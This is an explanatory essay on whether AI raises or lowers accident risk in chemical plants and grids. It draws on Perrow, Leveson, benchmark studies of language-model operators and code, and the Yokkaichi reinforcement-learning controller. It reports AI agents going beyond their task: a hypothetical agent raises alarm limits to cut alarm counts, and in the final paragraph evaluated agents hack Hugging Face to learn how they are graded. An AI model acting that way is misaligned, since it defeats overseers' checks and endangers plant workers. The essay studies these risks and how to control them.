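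Perrow's theory of normal accidents covers fewer disasters than its reputation suggests. He classed Bhopal, Chernobyl, Challenger and the Exxon Valdez oil spill as avoidable accidents in which designers, managers and workers made large mistakes. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) added Fukushima and BP's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, and wrote that complexity and coupling had "aided" such accidents without causing them. In a true normal accident everyone tries hard to be safe, which was clearly not the case at Texas City or Buncefield. Perrow had predicted a major nuclear disaster within a decade of 1984, and Chernobyl exploded in 1986, but he classed it as avoidable, so it does not support his theory.

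The Bhopal disaster led Charles Perrow to extend his normal accident theory. Hundreds of plants with the potential for a similar disaster had run for decades, yet only Bhopal had one on that scale. A release becomes a catastrophe only if there is also a spark or wind in the wrong direction, and people nearby who have had no warning. The US government counted 17 American releases over 20 years that could have been as catastrophic as Bhopal but lacked these other conditions. So even if AI makes dangerous releases more common, many years could pass before one of them kills a large number of people.

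### Organisations that seem to manage it

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, looked instead at organisations that ran hazardous technology for long periods with very few serious accidents. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and electricity grids, among others, and called them high reliability organisations.

Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld later described what such organisations have in common. Staff worry about failures they haven't yet seen, and they treat a quiet period as a sign that they may not be looking hard enough. They distrust simple explanations and keep close track of what the equipment is doing. They practise improvising, and in an emergency the decision goes to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank. This was also a reply to Perrow's dilemma. Leaders set the goals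 and training centrally, and because front-line staff share those goals and training, they can make decisions on their own. On an aircraft carrier, for example, the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing.

Scott Sagan, an American political scientist, tested the two theories against each other in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose the US nuclear weapons system, which had never had an accidental detonation and so looked like a success for high reliability theory. He found a long series of close calls. One night during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm that also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, the alarm was wrongly wired and sounded the order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped them on the runway.

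Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained this record better, and added that organisations often fail to learn from such events because groups inside them protect their own interests. His result is less decisive than it looks, because the same near misses could show either how lucky the United States was or how well its defences worked, as Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) point out in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. Neither theory specifies how many near misses would count against it.

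### Terms that are hard to measure

Leveson and colleagues, who mostly approach safety as engineers, blame the stalemate on vague definitions. Perrow gave examples of complexity and coupling but no way to measure them. In a footnote he admitted that he might have placed industries on his chart partly by how often they seemed to have system accidents, which would make the theory circular. The chart also predicts accidents poorly, since commercial aircraft are in its most dangerous corner but have a remarkably low accident rate.

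Their other counterexample is weaker. They say Perrow rated manufacturing as low-risk although refineries and chemical plants have many accidents, but he put chemical plants in the same corner as nuclear ones. Their objection that he gave a whole industry a single position is stronger. Engineers choose how tightly to couple a design, and Perrow himself mentioned that Canadian reactors were reportedly more forgiving than American ones. He also treated backup equipment as the main way to improve safety, although engineers can often remove the hazard or simplify the plant. Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, likewise finds the concepts ill-defined, and adds that the theory applies to very few accidents.

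The research on high reliability is similarly vague. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers decoupled it, keeping aircraft far apart and dividing the sky into sectors. A sailor who aborts a carrier landing can only be making the safe choice, because the pilot flies round and tries again. At busy airports, however, pilots who broke off a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off on a crossing runway. The organisations that the Berkeley researchers studied also used stable technology that they understood almost completely, and safety was often their main purpose. A refinery exists to sell fuel, and one that installs new AI gives up some of the stability that the researchers thought important.

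Perrow was probably wrong that accidents in whole industries are inevitable, but part of his theory is still useful to engineers. Complexity and tight coupling make a particular design harder to control, and engineers can ask how a proposed change would affect each.

### What AI does to the two properties

A simple control loop connects one reading to one valve. A learned controller that takes in 200 readings and adjusts 20 set values has 4,000 possible paths from a reading to an adjustment. Many of these paths will hardly matter. Conventional controllers that handle many variables have the same problem to some extent, but engineers can usually inspect their equations. In a learned controller, training sets the strength of the paths, so a faulty sensor in one unit may move a valve in another through a connection that isn't on any engineering drawing.

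Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, apply Perrow's theory to AI and argue that giving AI a larger role makes a system harder to comprehend, and so more prone to normal accidents. Their best evidence is decades old and comes from adaptive controllers, which keep re-estimating how a plant responds. These controllers sometimes ran steadily for a long time and then broke into violent oscillation, a fault that engineers called bursting. During the calm period, the readings varied too little for the controller to estimate the plant's behaviour properly, so its estimates drifted until control became unstable. The oscillation then provided the information the controller needed to correct itself. An operator would have seen a smoothly running plant suddenly become unstable and then recover, with no broken part to explain it.

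Accidents in which no part breaks also happen with ordinary software. Leveson and colleagues describe the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose legs produced a brief, expected signal as they unfolded. The software treated this signal as touchdown, as its specification required, and shut off the engines too early.

AI also adds to what Perrow called indirect information. At Three Mile Island, a light showed only that a valve had been sent the command to close, and operators took it to mean that the valve was closed. Operators can make the same kind of mistake if a screen displays a model's estimate of the level in a tank in the same way as a measurement. An AI agent that reports a valve as closed because it sent the command would reproduce the Three Mile Island fault exactly.

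AI's effect on coupling depends on how much time it leaves for someone to step in. Williams and Yampolskiy suggest estimating, for each thing the AI can affect, how long its output takes to have an effect, how visible the system's state is, how often a person looks, and how easily that person could correct a fault. A model that advises on maintenance leaves days to step in, while a learned controller running a fast reaction may leave seconds. These questions are sensible, but scoring coupling and complexity brings back the old problem, because Williams and Yampolskiy rate coupling from 1 to 5 even though they concede that fine distinctions in it are likely to be arbitrary.

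AI could also help to spot that several small oddities are connected, which people fail to do in a normal accident. In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, Dietterich (2018) argues that people and AI should together form a high reliability organisation. The AI systems he proposes would monitor the equipment, the staff and the AI's own behaviour for anomalies and near misses, and would pass each problem to the person best able to deal with it. At Three Mile Island, software that compared the falling pressure with the high temperature in the pipe beyond the relief valve might have recognised a leak within minutes, provided it gave those readings more weight than the valve's indicator light. A model trained on years of normal running, in which the light and the valve always agreed, might have learned to rely on the light, as the operators did.

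Such a monitor is itself an added safety device, with the drawbacks Perrow described. Dietterich's example of a difficult case is face recognition by police in South Wales, which produced 2,451 false alarms and 234 correct matches over 15 deployments. He thinks a careful organisation could check every alarm at a public event but an officer in a gunfight could not, and he advises against deploying AI where the people around it cannot be reliable. A control room during an upset is probably more like the gunfight. Williams and Yampolskiy add that a system that only reports a malfunction is easier to deal with than one that gives a plausible but wrong explanation for it.

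Dietterich would go further and let the AI halt operations when it detects overconfidence or inattention in the team. This resembles the sailor's power to abort a landing, but whether halting is safe depends on what happens next. A refinery has to start up again after a shutdown, and the Texas City tower overflowed during a startup. Disconnecting a large generator from a strained grid can spread the disturbance.

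Both papers argue about how AI can be expected to affect accidents, but neither compares accident rates at plants with and without it. Measuring the effect would require examining particular designs, as Leveson and colleagues advise. Researchers could record which readings can influence which valves, how long operators have to respond, and how often unexplained upsets occur, both before and after a company installs a model.

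Perrow's preferred remedy, besides abandoning the most dangerous systems, was to build systems from modules, so that a failure in one stays there and engineers can test each separately. AI can fit this design if each model serves one unit and has no influence over the others. But a plant-wide optimiser saves money by coordinating units that used to run separately, often by using up the spare capacity between them, and this couples the units more tightly.

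## The view that AI adds new ways to fail

A hazard study team can list the ways a valve might fail, such as sticking open, sticking shut, leaking or moving too slowly, and write down what would happen after each. People who hold the third view argue that nobody can write such a list for a learned component, and that some of its failures don't look like failures to control room operators. If they are right, even a careful company with a fairly simple plant could have an accident it hadn't prepared for.

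CISA's joint guidance of December 2025 includes a table of ten risks, which is the nearest thing to an official list. Most would have been familiar to an engineer installing computer control in the 1980s: poor data, incompatible equipment, added complexity, false alarms and staff who come to depend on the system. A few are more specific to AI. Models can become less accurate as conditions change, their outputs are hard to explain, and language models can make up plausible but false answers. The table lists this last problem as one reason language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions.

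The table describes likely consequences but gives no rates or cases, so it records what informed people worry about. The guidance also includes a fictional example of a model that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, and the only risk it lists there is replacing equipment too early. It is surely more dangerous if the model misses a failure after the company has stopped inspecting the equipment.

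### Conditions the model has not seen

Training adjusts a model until its errors on the training data are small, but its errors can be large in conditions the data doesn't cover. When a plant enters such conditions, the model usually still produces a normal-looking number. Plant startups are an obvious danger, because a plant that runs steadily for months produces very little data about them.

An AI model may also learn unsafe practices from its training data. Nearly every recorded startup of the Texas City tower had gone outside its operating limits, so a model trained on those records would have learned to treat an overfilled tower as normal.

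Developers often train learned controllers in simulation because letting them experiment on a real reactor would be unsafe. *HOFLON* (2025), a paper on controlling plant startups, calls realistic simulation of chemical plants a major challenge for this kind of training. *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a controller for a stirred reactor and warns that differences between the real process and the model can make the trained controller suboptimal. It proposes further training on data from the running plant. This may well recover the lost yield, but it also means the controller keeps changing after the hazard study is finished.

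Even long testing can miss dangerous failures in an AI controller. Williams and Yampolskiy describe an experiment by Jonathan Uesato and colleagues, who deliberately searched for disturbances that would make a trained agent fail. They found failures that random disturbances would almost never have produced. A controller could therefore pass thousands of hours of tests with simulated noise and still respond disastrously to a particular combination of readings.

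The same problem can develop slowly, through drift, as when a heat exchanger fouls or a supplier changes the feedstock. Suppose a model estimates a product's purity between laboratory samples. Engineers who take a sample every day will notice when the estimates start to go wrong, but a company that cut back its sampling because the model was so accurate may not.

### Running close to a limit

Many processes are most profitable when run near a limit. For example, a hotter reactor may convert more of its feed, so any optimiser whose objective includes yield will tend to raise the temperature. How much danger this adds depends on how accurately the optimiser models variation in the process.

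Suppose the temperature varies around its set value in a bell curve. If the set value is four standard deviations below the limit, about one reading in 32,000 exceeds the limit. At three standard deviations, about one in 740 does. If the optimiser estimated the standard deviation from a calm month and the true figure is 50% larger, a margin of three estimated standard deviations is only two true ones, and about one reading in 44 exceeds the limit.

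Conventional optimisers do this too, but engineers normally build the limit into the calculation as a fixed constraint. Reinforcement learning trains a controller by scoring its results, and crossing the limit often only lowers the score. If a controller gains 100 points an hour by running hot and loses 5,000 each time it crosses the limit, it still gains points overall as long as it crosses less than once every 50 hours. Engineers can raise the penalty, but a large one may keep the controller too far from the limit to be useful. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) lists constraint handling as a remaining problem when the method is used in chemical processes.

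The safety instrumented system should still shut the plant down when the temperature gets too high. But more shutdowns mean more restarts and some temptation to move the shutdown limit.

### Plausible advice that makes things worse

A language model can write an isolation procedure that names the wrong valve, in the same confident style as a correct one. CISA notes that developers usually build randomness into these models, so the same question can get a different answer when it is asked again.

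*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) tested language models as plant operators during faults. The simulated plant made acetone in a reactor and purified it in a distillation column, with 22 alarms and 11 independent safety functions. The tests covered 20 combinations of faults, including failed pumps, a leaking drum and lost cooling. The models could change set values, cut the feed or start a spare pump, but could not bypass the safety functions.

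The plant stopped in 18 of the 20 scenarios with no agent, and in nine when GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, could act every five minutes without any check on its judgement. The agent helped overall, mostly by starting spare pumps.

The agent failed in strange ways. In the leaking-drum scenario, it lowered the drum's target level, which drew liquid out faster while the leak was draining it. The plant shut down about 23 minutes into the run, compared with 46 minutes without the agent. In another scenario, with a restricted hydrogen vent, the agent's repeated changes to feed and pressure upset the column downstream, and the plant shut down after the original fault had gone. Giving the models more information did not reliably help. In several further trials, both GPT-5 nano and a larger model had the relevant readings but still proposed sending more liquid out of a draining drum.

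Vyas and Mercangöz also compared ways of checking each action before it took effect:

| Check on the agent's actions | Stops with GPT-5 nano, acting repeatedly | Stops with Llama 3.2 3B, acting on new alarms or faults |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond a valid command | 9 | 13 |
| Review by the same language model | 11 | 15 |
| Simulation of the next 30 minutes | 5 | 12 |
| Written rules on evidence, authority and procedure | 5 | 7 |

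They ran each combination once, so the difference between nine and eleven could easily be chance. The simulation used for checking was an exact copy of the simulated plant, and no real site has a simulation that accurate. They also paused the plant's clock while the agents worked, although average decision times ranged from about eight seconds to nearly seven minutes. The models were small and cheap, and stronger ones might do better. Stops include protective shutdowns, so the count measures lost production more than danger.

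*Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment* (Iqbal, 2026) reports a weakness that matters more for accidents. Five models assessed 60 scenarios. They were almost perfect when a single sensor passed its limit, but gave no precautionary warning when several sensors were high and each was still below its limit. Perrow thought operators would miss such combinations of small anomalies, and Dietterich hoped AI would notice them. The study is a small, single-author preprint that tested models that are now old, such as GPT-4o, so it is weak evidence about newer ones.

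Liang and Groll (2026), in *Large Language Model Agent for User-friendly Chemical Process Simulations*, connected a language model to a commercial process simulator so that engineers could give instructions in plain English. They found this promising, but the model oversimplified and made calculation errors, and they concluded that an expert still has to oversee it.

### Control code that compiles

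The local controllers in a plant run short programs in a loop. On each pass, called a scan, the program reads the sensors and sets the outputs. A compiler can check that a program obeys the rules of the programming language, but it cannot check whether the equipment will do what the programmer expects.

In *PLCWorld*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran programs written by six language models on simulated factory equipment. In one typical mistake, the program tells a gripper to close, waits a fixed time and raises a lift without checking that the gripper has closed. If the gripper is slow, the lift goes up without the part. The operators at Three Mile Island similarly believed that a valve had closed when it had only been commanded to close.

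The benchmark has 100 tasks, which the researchers tested under 473 sets of conditions. GPT-5.5 succeeded in about 84 per cent of both the easy and the medium cases, but in under 25 per cent of the hard ones, in which independent jobs share equipment. Its programs for hard tasks also broke a safety constraint in 65 per cent of the motion-control runs and 32 per cent of the material-handling runs. A basic check of format and connections before the run gave little protection, as 37 per cent of the cases whose program passed it still ended in failure or a safety violation.

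Four published methods that generate code and then verify it brought no consistent improvement. In one case, the program would not release a part until the receiver confirmed that it had the part, but the receiver could confirm this only after the release. The generated tests contained the same mistake, so the program passed them and then got stuck.

Kim and colleagues gave the six models one attempt each time, without tools or a chance to revise. The tasks come from factory handling, and nobody has compared the simulated equipment with real machines. A human programmer's first draft would contain mistakes too, which is why companies test control code before using it.

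However, the tests have to be fairly fine-grained. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (2026) evaluated programs from eight models on 301 tasks, and the share that behaved correctly was 12 percentage points lower than the share that compiled. Checking only every fifth scan missed about 34 of 157 faulty behaviours, because some wrong outputs appeared only briefly. A method that combined several drafts, compiler feedback and self-written tests raised the pass rate from 75 to 83 per cent.

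### Hazard studies written by the model

A fault in control code may show up in testing, but a scenario left out of a hazard study can go unnoticed until it happens.

In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same plant drawing and compared their worksheets with an expert's. All four scored above 86 per cent for similarity, but only 19 to 37 per cent of the scenarios made sense, presumably because a worksheet can contain the right vocabulary and still match a deviation with a cause that could not produce it. The models mostly proposed procedures as safeguards, and these work only if people follow them. The method is appealing because the cheapest model cost only about one US cent per worksheet.

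These were also older models. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out two other kinds of hazard analysis unaided, and both showed weaknesses.

AI agents can now produce far more safety documentation. The agents in *ChemE-as-Code* (2026) drafted a hazard study listing 72 scenarios, 59 safeguards and 46 recommended actions for an ammonia plant. They also drafted a relief valve study that calculates the required capacity for five valves and leaves eight further cases for later. The documents label every hazard entry as a proposal and state that no human team has reviewed any of the work. The danger is that a company under schedule pressure might ask a team to check such a draft in an afternoon.

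*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) argues that an AI-drafted hazard analysis narrows what the team considers. People check the hazards on the page instead of looking for missing ones, and they doubt themselves when they think of something the AI left out. Managers who see a draft appear in minutes may also shorten the team's meetings. Siddique treats these effects as multiplying, so three effects that each left the team with 80 per cent of its ability to find new hazards would together leave it with 51 per cent.

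The theory is plausible but largely unmeasured. Siddique estimates that reviewers spend 60 to 70 per cent of their effort on checking, but this figure does not come from an experiment. He advises teams to do their own analysis first and only then ask the AI what they missed, which has little downside even if his numbers are wrong.

### A component without a list of faults

If a learned controller reads 40 instruments, and each can be low, normal or high, there are about 12 billion billion possible combinations of readings. A conventional program must handle just as many, but engineers can read its rules and group the combinations into a manageable number of cases. The learned controller appears as one box on the plant drawing, but Kroll and colleagues observe that a large model may look like a single component while containing a vast number of interacting parts.

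CISA accepts that adding AI "inevitably" creates new failure states and tells plant owners to include them in their safety procedures. Nobody can list every failure state of a learned controller, but a team can still treat "wrong output" as a single failure and ask what would happen if the output took its worst value at the worst moment. This works well for a model that moves one valve. If the model adjusts 20 setpoints, the worst combination may be hard to identify.

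The list may also go out of date even if nobody at the plant changes anything. A vendor that hosts a model can replace it overnight, and the new version might omit a step that the old one always included in its maintenance instructions. The plant's management-of-change process will catch this only if somebody there knows about the update.

CISA recommends contracts that require the vendor to disclose any sign that the AI can give improper advice, and that let the plant switch AI features off. An update that the vendor believes is an improvement might not trigger such a notice. Researchers working on plant agents are beginning to recognise the problem. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) includes managing a model over its lifetime among the constraints on deployment.

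### One model at many sites

If 50 plants each have an independent one-in-1,000 chance of a control fault on a given day, one will have a fault about every 20 days, and all 50 will almost never fail together. If they share a model and the fault is in the model, the average number of faults can be the same, but they all happen on the same day.

This matters most for electricity, because grid operators keep only enough reserve to replace a few large generators. German rules once required solar installations to disconnect when the grid's frequency reached 50.2 hertz. As solar power grew, so much capacity shared this setting that a single disturbance could have removed more power than the European reserve could replace. The problem did not involve AI, but Germany had to refit around 300,000 installations to fix it. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about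 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines and hospitals around the world.

Chemical plants are less exposed to this. A bad recommendation sent to 50 refineries does harm only where local conditions are also wrong, and each refinery has its own protection. Sharing a model also means that a fault found at one site can be corrected at all of them. No published case shows a shared AI model causing simultaneous accidents at industrial plants, so the argument rests on these ordinary failures.

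### An agent that does more than its task

An AI agent chooses its own steps towards a goal, including some that the person who set the goal may not have thought to rule out. Someone might ask an agent to reduce the number of nuisance alarms in a control room. Repairing the faulty sensors would reduce it, and so would raising the alarm limits. If the agent can change the alarm settings and its instructions mention only the number of alarms, it may well raise the limits. A contractor could do the same, but would probably know that the limits are there for a reason and might lose a licence for changing them.

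The usual defence is to restrict what the agent can do, as Vyas and Mercangöz did with their short list of commands. In a separate test, their written rules blocked 12 of 20 proposals designed to be inadmissible, such as bypassing a protective function or opening an emergency vent without evidence that it was needed. Such restrictions are harder to write for engineering agents, which need access to drawings, code and work orders to be useful.

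### Accidents in which nothing broke

Kroll and colleagues argue that AI is not so new that safety has to be reinvented for it. They draw on Nancy Leveson, an American engineer who has argued for decades that accidents can happen even when every component works as specified. She regards safety as a property of the whole system. It depends on whether each action is safe in its particular situation, which can't be judged from a list of broken parts.

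The British safety engineer Trevor Kletz described an example that Leveson often uses. A computer controlled a chemical reactor, and its programmers had been told that if anything went wrong, it should leave all the valves alone and sound an alarm. One day a signal reported low oil in a gearbox. The computer sounded the alarm and left the valves as they were, as specified. But it had just added catalyst and was about to increase the cooling water. The reactor overheated, and its contents escaped through the relief valve.

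The best-known case is the Therac-25, a Canadian radiotherapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, several of whom died. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened. The machine treated patients with either electrons or X-rays, and X-rays needed a far stronger beam with a metal target in its path. At a clinic in Tyler, Texas, an operator selected X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry to electrons within about eight seconds. The software was still setting the magnets and did not register the correction, so the patient received the strong beam with no target in the way. The screen showed "Malfunction 54", but operators routinely saw unexplained messages like this, and the operator pressed the key to proceed.

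An earlier model, the Therac-20, contained the same software error, but separate hardware prevented an overdose. The designers of the Therac-25 removed much of that hardware because they trusted the software. Their safety analysis largely omitted the software, and the manufacturer at first told hospitals that an overdose was impossible. Kroll and colleagues cite the case mainly to illustrate this overconfidence and how people discounted reports.

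These accidents show that technology could fail without a broken part before AI, but AI failures may still be harder to trace and correct. Once investigators knew where to look, they could find the faulty logic in the Therac-25 and state the exact conditions that triggered it. A learned controller usually has no faulty line of code to find. Its developers can retrain it until one bad response disappears, but the retraining may change other responses that nobody was examining.

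On this evidence, the proposed failures sort roughly as follows:

| Failure | Older counterpart | What AI changes | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions outside the training data | Controllers tuned for one operating range | Output can look normal far outside the range | Old but worse |
| Slow drift | Gauges that lose calibration | Little, if engineers keep checking against measurements | Merely old |
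| Running close to a limit | Conventional optimisers | The limit may only be a deduction from a score | Old but worse |
| Faults that nobody can list | Therac-25 software | No readable rules to inspect or correct | Old but worse |
| A vendor's unannounced change | The Buncefield switch | A hosted model can change with no one visiting the site | Old but worse |
| One fault at many sites | German solar installations | Little so far | Merely old |
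| Fabricated advice, procedures or code | Careless drafts by people | Software now writes fluent text with no basis in the plant | New for software |
| Steps that nobody asked for | Contractors who exceed their instructions | Software now chooses its own route to a goal | New for software |

The last two come mainly from language models and the agents built on them. A plant that only uses predictive models to monitor its pumps has mostly older problems, and its engineers already have methods for dealing with many of them.

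Fabrication is the hardest to classify as a new way to fail, because people also write bad procedures. Coworkers can usually guess where a tired engineer will make mistakes, such as on an unfamiliar unit or at the end of a long shift. Nobody has yet worked out where a language model's mistakes concentrate in plant work, though the results from Kim and colleagues suggest looking first at jobs that share equipment.

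## The view that existing protection can contain AI and that AI can prevent accidents

Engineers who hold the fourth view can accept that nobody will ever list all the ways a learned controller might fail. Designers of hazardous plants assume that any control system will fail at some point, so they install separate equipment to stop the process when it does. On this view, a plant with such equipment can use an AI controller without having to trust it.

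Under IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems, a company must assume that its basic control system will fail dangerously at least once every 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, unless it has built that system to the standard's requirements for safety equipment. If a separate shutdown system fails one time in 1,000 when the plant needs it, the two would fail together about once in 11,000 years. A learned controller that failed ten times as often would shorten that to about 1,100 years, and another layer of protection that fails one time in ten would bring it back to 11,000. Engineers can do this calculation without knowing why the controller fails, as long as they have a cautious estimate of how often it does and the other layers are independent of it and of one another.

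Japanese safety authorities make a similar argument in the Liaison Council of Three Ministries' *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021). They distinguish an external safety mechanism, which corrects a model's output (for example, by overwriting a valve setting outside a permitted range), from an independent safety system, which keeps the equipment safe whatever the model receives, calculates or sends. Where a plant has an independent system, the council accepts that the model itself may not have to meet any requirement for avoiding risk. It still expects a separate assessment at every plant, even for a model already running elsewhere, and a formal review of any resulting change to equipment or procedures. It also doubts that companies can currently make AI more reliable by combining several learned models, so the protection has to come from something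 other than additional AI.

### The butadiene column at Yokkaichi

The best-known example of this approach is at a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, which belonged to the chemical company JSR until April 2022 and now belongs to ENEOS Materials. The plant makes butadiene, a flammable raw material for synthetic rubber, and purifies it in a distillation column. Operators had to keep the liquid in the column at a steady level while using as much waste heat as possible to save steam. Rain or snow could suddenly cool the air and upset this balance. Conventional controllers could not handle this, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes.

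Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, produced with support from the control-equipment maker Yokogawa, reports a 2026 talk by Yoshiro Sakura, a production technology manager at ENEOS Materials. He said the company did not want to replace controllers that already worked, so it looked for a job that still needed frequent manual action, had a clear objective and useful data, and offered a worthwhile gain.

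The project began in August 2020. Engineers built a simulator of the column and trained the controller on it by reinforcement learning, using an algorithm that Yokogawa had developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. They then compared the controller's behaviour with past operating data, including periods when something had gone wrong. If they couldn't explain what it did, or the energy saving was unclear, they trained it further.

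For about six months after that, the controller only proposed valve settings, and operators typed in the ones they accepted. The Liaison Council of Three Ministries' *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021) describes the column at this advisory stage, when the model's output was already restricted to a range that was safe for the equipment.

The controller operated the valves for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Sakura said that nobody had to take over by hand and that no product fell outside its specification. Sakura also said that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". Rule-based limits restricted what the controller could do, the existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could switch the controller off. Yokogawa (2022) adds that the companies had planned how to respond if the AI malfunctioned.

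The operators were uneasy about the AI at first but later got used to it. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, an employee at the plant recalls that operators phoned several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of.

After a maintenance shutdown, the controller went back into service and worked through a seasonal temperature range of about 40°C. Yokogawa (2023) announced the controller's formal adoption in March and reported that it used 40 per cent less steam than manual control. According to a footnote, the comparison is with the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, so the whole plant's steam use must have fallen by less. By 2026, according to Sakura, the controller had been in routine use for more than four years without a problem caused by the model.

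All these figures come from the company that uses the controller or the company that sells it. The Japanese industry ministry subsidised the trial, and a manager from each company had sat on the committee that drew up the ministries' guidelines. The figures may still be right, and a plant that pays for its own steam has good reason to measure it properly. But the 2023 announcement is hard to reconcile with Yokogawa's later case study. The announcement lists as a benefit that the same model could stay in use after modifications to the plant, whereas the case study describes a new, more stable version that began running in April 2022, after the shutdown. If engineers have revised the model, the four years of operation cover more than one version of the controller.

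The record is also better evidence that the AI can control the column than that existing protection can contain its errors. Containment is tested only when the controller does something dangerous and another system has to stop it. Yokogawa's announcements give no figure for how often the rule-based limits overrode the AI or how often an interlock had to act. If neither ever did, the controller worked well, but the trial provided no new evidence about the protection layers behind it. Four uneventful years on one column also set only a loose upper limit on the chance of a rare failure.

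Keeping the liquid level steady removes only some of the danger in a butadiene plant. A controller like the one at Yokkaichi would not have prevented the November 2019 explosion of a butadiene unit at the TPC Group plant in Port Neches, Texas, which happened after solid polymer built up in a stagnant length of pipe and burst it.

### How AI might prevent accidents

Optimists also argue that AI can make a plant safer. Operators who adjust valves every 15 minutes do so about 35,000 times a year, and will sometimes make a mistake. Yokogawa claims that giving this job to AI helped prevent human error and reduced operators' stress. That is plausible, but the company does not compare the number of errors, alarms or shutdowns before and after the change.

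The second claimed benefit is earlier warning. In one of the seven examples that the Liaison Council of Three Ministries summarised, Chiyoda Corporation and Seibu Oil developed a model that predicts a sensor's reading from other plant data. A growing gap between the predicted and actual readings can reveal a fault long before the sensor reaches an alarm limit. In Yokogawa's example, AI estimates how fast a pipe is corroding and forecasts its thickness 30 days ahead, so that engineers can catch rapid corrosion between inspections.

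Yokogawa also expects the corrosion model to let companies keep pipes in service for longer. A company that does this gives up some of the added safety to lower its costs, and whether any remains depends on the model's accuracy. The council's summary lists the effects the developers expected and contains no accident figures.

Better alarm handling could also help, since operators may get more alarms than they can read during a plant upset. A BIC Magazine article promoting AI in refining cites an October 2024 plan by Chevron and Honeywell for software that suggests a specific response to each alarm. It also names six companies that use AI to predict maintenance needs, including ExxonMobil and BASF, but gives no measured effect on safety. In September 2026 the Texas company ControlRooms launched a set of AI agents that it says can find anomalies before conventional alarms go off. In its press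 release, Chemical Online's *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations*, the company claims use at more than 30 plants. The results it gives are financial, such as one customer's projection of $25 million in extra earnings by 2030.

Drones and cameras can also keep people away from hazards. At Texas City, keeping people away would have saved lives even if the tower had still overflowed. But people on site also notice problems, as the tanker drivers did at Buncefield. Mitsubishi Chemical and the electronics company NEC allowed for this when they built a model to look for corrosion in photographs of pipes. They designed it to run alongside the usual patrols.

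Researchers who don't sell these products have mostly tested them on simulated plants. Since 1993 many have used the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulation based on a real plant at Eastman Chemical. Good methods catch most of its standard faults quickly, but three are so faint that most methods miss them. Vyas and Mercangöz also used a simulated plant to test language-model agents. Such tests can measure how soon software detects a fault, but not whether a tired crew would act on the warning.

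A more convincing test would count how often safety systems had to act at many real plants, before and after each installed AI. Companies that follow the American Petroleum Institute's guidance on process safety indicators, first published in 2010, should already have this count. These events are far more common than explosions, so an improvement might show up within a few years.

### AI as a normal technology

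The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly that people can keep AI under control. *AI as Normal Technology*, their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to take decades to transform the economy, because even if a new method appears suddenly, it won't have much effect until somebody builds a product with it and organisations change how they work.

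Narayanan and Kapoor think AI takes longest to develop and adopt where mistakes could do serious harm. A program can learn chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could not let them learn by crashing. Narayanan and Kapoor also examined about 50 uses of prediction in decisions about people, such as estimating criminal risk, and found that most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. More complex models can go wrong in ways that testing misses. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in use. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do after they suspect an infection.

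None of these examples comes from an industrial plant. The nearest evidence is comments that Japanese plant owners made to the Liaison Council of Three Ministries. One said that without a proper way to assess reliability, it would leave only non-critical facilities to AI, and that unimportant facilities might not need inspecting at all. Those comments date from 2021 or earlier, and AI has improved a great deal since. Narayanan still expects the main effects to take decades, as he said in Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* in 2026. His argument is convincing for learned controllers, which need a simulator and months of trials, but less so for a language model that an engineer can open in a browser to draft a maintenance procedure.

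Narayanan and Kapoor favour methods of control that fall between having a person approve every action and relying on the model's own training to keep it safe. They argue that if a person has to approve every action, either the person starts approving automatically or the system becomes so slow that a less safe competitor wins, and that relying on training is no better. The methods in between, many of which engineers already use, include audits, monitoring, defaults that return a system to a safe state, and circuit breakers that halt it at a set threshold. They would also give software access only to what it needs for its task. The Yokkaichi project fits this advice well, since operators approved every move for six months before the engineers relied on limits, alarms and interlocks.

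Existing protection works best when the AI has very few ways to act. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) discusses a case in which hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating gained access to the internet. The agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the evaluation graded them. A controller that can only set the position of two valves couldn't do anything comparable. An agent that can write code and change settings has many more ways to act, although it still can't reprogram a spring-loaded relief valve.

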